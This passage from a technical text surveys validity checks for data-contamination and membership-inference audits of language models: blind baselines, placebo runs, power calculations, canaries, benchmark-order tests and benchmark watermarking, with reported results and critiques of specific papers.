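An auditor who doesn't have the intended reference can't calculate how much error the actual one causes. But they can run the same measurement on a case where they already know the answer, or change the reference and see whether the conclusion changes. Most of these checks take little effort, and any of them can expose a bad reference, but passing them all doesn't prove that the reference is good.

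### Blind baselines

A *blind baseline* is a classifier that tries to separate the suspect texts from the controls without using the target model. If it succeeds, the texts differ in ways unrelated to the target's training, and a test that uses the target may be detecting the same differences.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built such classifiers for eight published datasets that researchers use to evaluate membership tests. They tried three simple methods:

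- Extract the dates in a text and call it a member if they all fall before a cutoff.
- Train a classifier on which words appear, using 80% of the texts, and test it on the rest.
- Find short sequences of words or characters that are much more common in members, and flag any text that contains one.

On every dataset, one of these beat the best published membership test. These are the shares of members caught on four of them:

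| Dataset | False positive rate | Best membership test | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (old and new Wikipedia pages) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers from two consecutive months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The books in the Gutenberg dataset were matched by publication year. But Project Gutenberg had changed the format of the preface it adds to each book, and some link endings had changed from ".htm" to ".html". With all formatting removed, the blind baseline still identified 16.6% of members.

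The captions in LAION-MI were filtered until a classifier could hardly tell members from non-members on average. The non-member captions came from a translation program that never produces certain characters. Few captions contained those characters, but almost all that did were members. An auditor should therefore report a blind baseline's true positive rate at a low false positive rate as well as its AUROC.

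If the blind baseline separates the texts, the target may still have trained on the suspect set, but this comparison can't show it. If the baseline doesn't separate them, the classifier may have been too weak, or the texts may differ in a way that only a language model can detect, such as how hard a question is. Braun therefore gives the blind classifier the texts' log-likelihoods under an independent language model. If that model trained on the benchmark, the baseline will separate the texts too well, and the auditor may miss a leak.

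Subtracting the blind baseline's accuracy from the test's result is risky. Braun simulated audits with no leak and subtracted a blind classifier's accuracy from that of a classifier that used the model's activations. The false positive rate was 3% when the blind classifier had 96 features and 99% when it had 1,200. The extra features made the blind classifier less accurate, so the subtraction removed too little. It is safer to use a blind baseline to decide whether to run the test than to correct the test's result.

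### Placebo runs

A *placebo run* applies the whole procedure to a case where there should be nothing to find. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that if an effect appears where it can't exist, the same effect elsewhere is suspect. In the 335-outcome study by Zarzecki and colleagues, LLM Dataset Inference flagged benchmark questions as training data even though OLMo 2 had reportedly not trained on them, so a similar flag on a model with undisclosed training data would mean little.

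Shihab and colleagues avoided a false finding by training a second model for comparison. They trained a small Pythia model on text that included only the answers to some benchmark questions. The model's scores for those questions differed from its scores for held-out ones by 0.19 standard deviations, which looked like a weak trace of the leak. A matching model trained without the answers showed the same difference, so it was not evidence of the leak.

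*How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines tests that give a model the start of a problem and check whether it completes the rest word for word. It recommends running these tests on problems of the same style that appeared after the model's training ended. When the prompt contained 80% of a problem, the test flagged 8.6% of problems known to be unseen. The set had only 60 such problems, which limits what it can show about any one model.

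The auditor must also repeat every analysis choice on the placebo, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026) stresses. Suppose an auditor tries 20 independent scores and reports the one with the lowest p-value. With no leak, at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 in 64% of audits. An auditor who ran the placebo with only the winning score would estimate the false positive rate at 5%.

Placebo results are noisy. Braun made a placebo by splitting the control set in two and subtracted the placebo result from the real comparison. Different splits gave results that varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the test's null distribution. Accounting for this variation raised the paper's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

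### How closely must the placebo match?

A placebo helps only if the reference error is about the same there as in the real audit. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, make that assumption explicit. They compare a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on rewrites that have the same numbers and answers. Because the rewrites may simply be harder, they make the same comparison on private questions that nobody has published:

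```
leak effect = benchmark gap − private gap, give or take ρ
```

The *transport radius*, ρ, is the largest difference between the two gaps that the auditor thinks could occur without a leak. Suppose the benchmark gap is between 4 and 10 points and the private gap is between −1 and 3. With ρ = 0, the leak effect is between 1 and 11 points. With ρ = 2, it is between −1 and 13, which includes zero, so the result is no longer evidence of a leak. The result is evidence of a leak only if ρ is less than 1 point.

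An auditor can't determine from the data which ρ is right. When Opoku and Banahene simulated a true mismatch of 5 points but assumed there was none, their interval contained the correct answer only 44.5% of the time. They recommend reporting the result for a range of values of ρ fixed in advance.

They found no evidence of a leak in five open models on two benchmarks. They then ran *positive controls*, in which they deliberately created a leak by fine-tuning four models on 100 of the questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. Because the rewrites were the reference, the comparison could reveal only about 6 of the 25 points. They estimate that it hid 76% of the gain, with an interval from 50% to 113%. A placebo run could not have revealed this, since a placebo contains no leak.

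### Swapping the reference

The auditor can also repeat the measurement with several references and report every result. For log-ratio scores, swapping the reference changes each text's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the target, so the auditor can check whether two references would give different results before running the target. If the suspect texts score 0.12 nats per token above the controls with one reference, 0.03 with another and −0.02 with a third, the evidence for a leak depends on choosing the first reference.

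Agreement among the references is harder to interpret, because they may share an error. Fu and colleagues, who reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection, point out that contamination tests that use a reference model assume it has not seen the text. If all three references trained on the benchmark, they could all make a leaked benchmark look clean.

Including a reference model older than the benchmark helps because it can't have seen the questions, though it may predict recent writing badly and so cause a false alarm. A recent reference is more likely to hide a leak, since it may have seen the questions too. If these are the main errors, a signal that persists with the recent reference is stronger evidence of a leak, and finding no signal with the old one is stronger evidence against it.

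Auditors can also swap the target. *How Much Is Left Matters* recommends running other model families on the same items to separate text that any model could complete from text that one model has memorized. If every family completes a problem, the problem may be predictable, or all the families may have trained on it.

### Stability of the controls

The auditor can also score the same controls under several models, or with several ways of reading their answers. Stronger models usually predict everything better, so the auditor should compare the gap between two groups of controls instead of their raw scores.

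Opoku and Banahene's private questions show that this gap can reverse when the scoring method changes. On science questions, the small model SmolLM2-1.7B did 8.8 points worse on the original wording than on the rewrites when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options, but 8.8 points better when they scored the letter it wrote. Chance may explain part of the change, since there were only 40 private questions, but an auditor should still check that a control result holds before applying it to another model or answer format.

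Stable controls are reassuring only about the controls. The suspect texts may still differ from them in a way that affects every model equally.

### How small a leak could an audit find?

Shihab and colleagues show how to estimate in advance the smallest leak that an audit could detect. Suppose a share α of a benchmark's questions was in the training data. Scores for unseen questions follow one distribution, P₀, and scores for seen questions follow another, P₁. A randomly chosen question's score then follows the mixture

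```
(1 − α) · P₀ + α · P₁
```

The leak moves the average score by α times the difference between the seen and unseen averages. The *efficacy* of a score is that difference measured in standard deviations:

```
efficacy = |seen average − unseen average| / standard deviation of unseen scores
```

With m questions, the leak moves the average by α · efficacy · √m standard errors. A one-sided test with a 5% false positive rate rejects at 1.645 standard errors. To reject 80% of the time, it needs a true shift that is 0.841 larger, or 2.486 in total. The smallest leak it can reliably detect is therefore

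```
smallest detectable α ≈ 2.486 / (efficacy · √m)
```

For an efficacy of 0.5 and 1,000 questions, this is 2.486 / (0.5 × 31.6) = 0.157, or about 16% of the benchmark. If 50 of the 1,000 questions had leaked, the audit would miss the leak about 80% of the time.

This assumes that the auditor knows the unseen average exactly. If they estimate it from 250 controls, the effective sample size falls from 1,000 questions to 1/(1/1,000 + 1/250) = 200, and the smallest detectable leak rises to 35%. With the same 250 controls, adding benchmark questions could not bring it below 31%.

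Many membership scores have an efficacy below 0.5. In Duan and colleagues' tests on the Pile, subtracting a reference model's loss gave an AUROC of 0.558. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, that corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.21. An audit of 1,000 questions could then reliably find only leaks of 38% or more.

Shihab and colleagues prove that the two distributions limit how much a better score can help. If no score can have an efficacy above 0.5, a test of 1,000 questions with a 5% false positive rate can detect a 1% leak at most about 13% of the time.

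The mixture has no term for a reference mismatch. With an efficacy of 0.5, a 20% leak moves the average by 0.1 standard deviations, as much as simpler wording did in the earlier t-test example.

### The validity gates

Shihab and colleagues therefore require an audit to pass four checks, which they call validity gates:

- A text-only classifier must not separate the seen and unseen texts. In their final experiment, the upper end of the 95% interval for its AUROC had to be 0.55 or less.
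- Scores for unseen controls must stay about the same whether or not the model trained on the leaked texts.
- The seen and unseen distributions must not change with the size of the leak.
- Near-duplicates of a question, or repeated answers to it, must count as one item.

They also measured the false positive rate directly. For the two stability gates, they required a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic under 0.15. This statistic is the largest difference between the shares of two sets of scores that fall below any given value.

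That limit is loose for a weak score. If the scores are normally distributed, it allows the unseen average to move by almost 0.38 standard deviations, while a 16% leak with an efficacy of 0.5 moves the benchmark's average by only 0.08. An auditor who borrowed the unseen average from another model could pass this gate and still mistake a shift in the controls for a leak. The scores in the channels that passed in the final experiment had efficacies of 1.67 to 3.47, so a 20% leak moved the average by 0.33 to 0.69.

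### Accurate predictions about the wrong comparison

Shihab and colleagues first tested their predictions on six *channels*, each a model paired with a collection of seen and unseen texts. The predictions explained 83% to 98% of the variation in how often the audits detected a leak. The average error was 3 to 11 percentage points, though the error reached 25 points in one channel where detection was neither rare nor almost certain.

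All six channels failed the blind gate. The seen and unseen texts came from different corpora, and a text-only classifier separated them with an AUROC of about 0.95. The method had accurately predicted how often an audit would detect a difference, but that difference came at least partly from the texts.

The other gates did not detect this mismatch. False positive rates were only 0.9% to 4.5% because the researchers measured them with placebo runs, which compared unseen texts with other unseen texts from the same pool and so left out the mismatch.

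For a cleaner experiment, they split a single corpus at random, trained a model on one half and used the other half as controls. They did this with six small models on Wikipedia and news text, and 9 of the 12 channels passed the gates. They then used the simple formula, adjusted for having 250 controls, to calculate how many items an audit would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% leak. The formula was too optimistic for all nine channels. Its answers ranged from 14 to 72 items, but audits of those sizes detected the leak only 1% to 74% of the time.

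For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the audit should have needed 31 items according to the formula, but it needed about 52. Shihab and colleagues think this is because the bell-curve approximation is inaccurate with so few items and their test was somewhat conservative, but they did not separate the two causes. The 1% result came instead from a score that worked best on the calibration texts but failed on the audit texts.

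The formula may be less misleading for larger audits. In three runs with a weaker score, it gave a required size of 208 to 371 items, and the audits reached 80% power by 256 to 512 items. The 16% figure for 1,000 questions is therefore rough and probably optimistic.

Their better method is simulation. They repeatedly draw scores from the calibration texts, run the actual test on them, and increase the number of items until the test detects the leak often enough. This gave audits with 79% to 92% power in eight of the nine channels. In the ninth, where the formula had led to 1% power, the simulation produced no recommended size.

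Both methods need examples of text the model was trained on and text it wasn't, which an outsider auditing a closed model usually lacks. How well the methods work also depends on the kind of leak. When Shihab and colleagues trained a model on benchmark questions, exact copies left a trace of 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases 0.70 and copies with shuffled words 0.44. An audit that can find exact copies might therefore miss a rewritten benchmark.

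### Checks for training anchors

The same reasoning applies to reference policies. Before preference training, a developer can count the pairs with a negative reference margin, ideally among answers of similar length. Someone then has to read a sample of those pairs to see whether the reference or the label is wrong. A low count is reassuring only for the kinds of answer in the dataset.

In KL-regularised training, the developer can use the same sampled answers to measure the policy's distance from several references. Suppose the distance from the current reference stays near 0.5 nats while the distance from an older checkpoint rises from 0.6 to 4 nats. The policy has moved towards answers to which the current reference assigns much more probability than the older one does, and those are the answers to read. Comparing the distances won't reveal a harmful act that both references make too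 likely.

The developer can also sample from the reference itself. If none of 10,000 answers contains a harmful act, the reference's rate of harmful acts on those prompts is probably below 0.03%. The rate could still be one in a million, and training could raise it.

### Checks for influence estimates

Researchers can check an influence ranking as Dai and colleagues did, by retraining the model once without the highest-ranked texts and once without an equal number of randomly chosen ones. They should repeat both runs with several random seeds. If removing the top texts changes the model no more than removing random ones, the ranking has failed to identify texts whose removal matters more. If it changes the model more, the top texts matter as a group, but any single one might not.

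The size of the retrained model matters too. König and colleagues point out that experiments on proxies alone can't show whether a result holds at a larger scale, so at least a few larger experiments are necessary. They also warn against replacing pretraining with fine-tuning to save money, because fine-tuning can exaggerate how much a model remembers.

### Which check suits which method?

| Method | Suitable check | Remaining blind spot |
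|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised training | Measure distance from several references on the same answers | Harmful behaviour that every reference makes too likely |
| Preference optimisation | Count negative reference margins and read a sample of those pairs | Behaviour that the pairs don't cover |
| Detection of AI-written text | Run the detector on human text by similar writers, and swap surrogates | Writers and chatbots missing from the test |
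| Membership test | Run a blind baseline and report its results at a low false positive rate | Differences in difficulty that the classifier can't detect |
| Contamination test | Run a blind baseline, a placebo and a positive control, and estimate the smallest detectable leak | Smaller leaks, and leaks that also improve scores on the controls |
| Influence estimate | Retrain without the top-ranked texts, and without random ones | The effect of a single text, and effects at larger scale |
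| Comparison with a base model | Repeat the comparison with the checkpoint from just before the training stage | Traits that both models already had |
| Comparison with a retrained model | Measure how much several retrained models differ from each other | Knowledge that the test questions don't bring out |

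## Can randomisation replace an estimated reference?

A tester who plans ahead may not need to estimate a reference. Before the model is trained, the tester draws one option at random from many equally likely ones, releases it and keeps the rest as controls. If the released option never reached the model, it differs from the controls only by chance.

Zhang and colleagues, who argue that nobody can measure the false positive rate of an ordinary membership test on a commercial model, prove that this design has a known one. Suppose a newspaper draws a string from N possible strings and adds it to its articles. Later it ranks all N by the model's loss, and concludes that the model trained on its string if that string is among the k with the lowest loss. Then

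```
false positive rate ≤ k/N
```

A model whose training did not depend on the draw may predict some strings much better than others. But only k strings can rank in the top k, and the newspaper had a 1/N chance of drawing each one, so the chance that its string ranks there is at most k/N. This holds for every such model, so the newspaper doesn't have to train a reference model. If its string ranks first of 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

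### Planted strings

A string planted for this purpose is a *canary*. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced the rank test as a measure of unintended memorisation, and converted the rank into bits of *exposure*:

```
exposure = log2(number of possible strings) − log2(rank)
```

A canary that ranks first of 1,000 has an exposure of about 10 bits. Small positive values mean little, because random ranks give a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, according to *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023). *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) ranks planted codes among all 10,000 four-digit numbers, and notes that a model may not produce a code even if that code ranks first. Ranking can therefore detect traces that are too weak for extraction.

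Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, appended random strings to documents and trained small models on them. In models with 70 million parameters, detection became stronger as they marked more documents, with little gain beyond about 200. Longer strings also helped, because their average loss varies less. As the training data grew, a string placed in 256 documents became harder to detect in the 70-million-parameter model, but detection hardly changed in one with 410 million.

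Wei and colleagues also tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on hashes that happened to be in its training data. A hash is a nearly random string computed from a file. They compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings of the same length. At a false positive rate of 5%, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than about 90 times. One 128-character hash stood out by about 10 standard deviations after 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100. Because nobody drew these hashes for a test, they are better evidence of what a large model retains than of the false positive rate.

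If a developer's filter removes the canary, the test misses the training but doesn't produce a false accusation. A more serious problem arises if the rest of the training data depends on the draw. If another website copies an article with its canary, the model may learn the string from that copy. A low rank would then show that the string reached the training data, but not that the developer took it from the newspaper. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in the page's code, where few people would read or repeat it.

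### The order of a benchmark

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of a benchmark's questions as the random choice. If that order is random and the model never trained on the file, the published order should be no more probable under the model than any other. The tester shuffles the questions m times and calculates

```
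p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)
```

If the model gives the published order a higher probability than each of 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. Much smaller p-values would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the benchmark into 50 parts, compare each part's published order with the average of 51 shuffles, and run a t-test on the differences. Very small p-values from this version rely on the t-test's approximation as well as on the random order.

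They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, which they had shuffled themselves. The three test sets that appeared once had p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test did not detect them. The seven that appeared 10 to 100 times all had p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In further runs, the test began to detect test sets at about four exposures.

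With an existing benchmark, the tester has to assume that the questions were in random order. If someone sorted them by topic, each question helps predict the next, and even a model that never saw the file gives the published order a higher probability, which causes a false alarm. Numbered questions have the same effect. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of the MMLU files, and excluded the files that their test flagged for GPT-2 or BioMedLM, neither of which had trained on the benchmark. Fu and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for coding and reasoning tasks. A publisher can remove the doubt for any kind of question by shuffling the file before release and saying so.

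Oren and colleagues found little evidence of leaks in four widely used open models. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the science benchmark ARC-Easy, which they consider borderline given how many tests they ran. But the test can miss a leak. A developer who shuffles the questions again before training removes the evidence, and the model can learn the order only if it reads many of the questions together.

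### When a poor reference model does no harm

The order of the training data can serve the same purpose. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a developer wants to know whether another company built its model from the developer's. Models retain more of what they saw late in training. If the developer shuffled its data, it can check whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to the texts that came later. An independent model should show no such pattern. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six.

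They can also subtract an independent reference model's log-likelihoods, which removes some of the variation between easy and hard texts. A poor reference adds an error to each text's score, as in any log-ratio, but the error can't depend on an order that the developer chose at random. The error adds scatter, which might hide a copied model, but it can't make an independent model look copied.

### A watermarked benchmark

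A publisher can also put the random choice into the wording of the questions. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, do this in three steps:

1. Draw a secret key. For each pair of preceding tokens, the key marks a random half of the vocabulary as "green".
2. Have a language model rephrase every question, with the probability of green tokens raised, and publish the result.
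3. Run the published questions through the suspect model and count how often its most likely next token is green.

A model that never trained on the questions should predict green tokens about half the time. After one model had trained on ARC-Easy 16 times, 53% of its roughly 47,000 scored predictions were green, a small excess but one with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹.

Sander and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and varied the number of exposures. These are the p-values, with the gain in accuracy in percentage points:

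| Exposures | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (+5.1) |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (+9.5) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model is clean. The p-value is the probability that a clean model would score at least this high. If only one in 1,000 models had trained on the benchmark, about half of the models flagged at p = 0.001 would be clean.

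Rephrasing can also change what the benchmark measures. The models that Sander and colleagues tested kept their ranking on ARC-Easy. But on MMLU, one small Llama model's accuracy rose from 38% to 42% with the new wording, even without a watermark. Some questions stopped making sense, especially in mathematics, although a larger rephrasing model repaired some of them. A developer can also evade the test by rephrasing the questions again or by training only on the answers.

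### Ranking the key

The p-values in the table assume that predictions are independent. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, found signs that this assumption fails when a particular model, text and key interact. They instead use the key as a canary, scoring the same predictions with up to a million random keys and ranking the real key's score among the results.

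They used this test on Qwen3-1.7B, in training runs of 10 billion tokens that included watermarked documents. It couldn't detect the documents after only one exposure. In models trained from scratch, a clear signal appeared by eight exposures. In the same trials, tests based on loss separated trained from untrained models almost perfectly even after one exposure. But those tests need the model's losses, along with matched unseen texts or other trained models, and they have no known false positive rate.

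Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) report in *STAMP Your Content* detecting benchmarks that appeared only once in a model's training data. They rephrase a benchmark several times with different keys, publish one version and compare the model's perplexity on it with its perplexity on the private versions. For a 1-billion-parameter model that had seen each of four benchmarks once, the p-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁶.

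These values may be too low. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) found in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* that STAMP's false positive rate on clean models can exceed its nominal level. One likely reason is that Rastogi and colleagues chose one version for the whole benchmark, while their t-test treats every question as separate evidence. With one published version and nine private ones, a strict rank test could not give a p-value below 0.1. A publisher could fix this by drawing a version separately for each question.

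Huang and colleagues' own method needs only the text a model writes. They draw 250 pairs of words at random and edit the benchmark so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They ask the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and check whether the chosen pairs appear together unusually often. They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on three benchmarks for three passes each, and the median p-value was below 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

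### An unlucky draw

Randomisation guarantees a false positive rate on average over possible draws, but a publisher makes only one draw. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, one of two keys scored high even on models that had never trained on watermarked text. A publisher who tested 50 models with such a key might wrongly accuse many of them.

Companies that watermark their chatbots' output face the same problem. A watermark lets them recognise their own text without a surrogate model, but each company uses one key for everything. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a company with a bad key has a rate of 10%. In the paper's reconstruction of OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, the average was close to the advertised 1%, but some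 keys had much higher rates.

Google's SynthID failed for a different reason. Its detector sets the threshold using a sample of unwatermarked text, so it still depends on an estimated reference. When Dao and colleagues ran the detector on Python code, which differed from the sample, its false-positive rate exceeded the advertised rate with every key.

For watermarks with a valid average false positive rate across keys, they recommend a stricter threshold. If the average is at most t, at most a share t/a of keys can have a rate above a. With t = 0.000025, no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%. A canary test would need at least 40,000 possible strings to reach that threshold, and the stricter threshold would make any test miss more real cases.

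Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest screening out keys that score high on clean models. The comparison keys should then pass the same screening, or the real key is no longer a random draw from the set.

### Data that nobody prepared

None of these designs can test an ordinary newspaper article published last year. Nobody chose its wording at random, so it has no equally likely alternatives, and writing some afterwards reintroduces the problem of mismatched controls. Rastogi and colleagues showed this with rephrased benchmarks. A simple word-count classifier separated the original questions from a model's rephrasings with an AUROC above 0.8 on four of five benchmarks, but did no better than chance at separating rephrasings made with different keys.

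The newspaper can mark its future articles, but a positive result would apply only to those. Existing data can be tested this way only if they already contain a random choice, such as a hash or a benchmark that its creators shuffled, and the tester has good evidence that the choice was random.

### Why a training anchor is different

A reference policy serves a different purpose from a set of controls. KL-regularised training and DPO need the probabilities that a trusted policy would give to each answer, and a random draw can't produce them. The company with the customer-service assistant could train 100 candidate references and pick one at random. It could then test whether later training had left the assistant closer to that reference than to the other 99. But if all 100 give out customers' addresses, an assistant that stays close to any of them will probably do so too.
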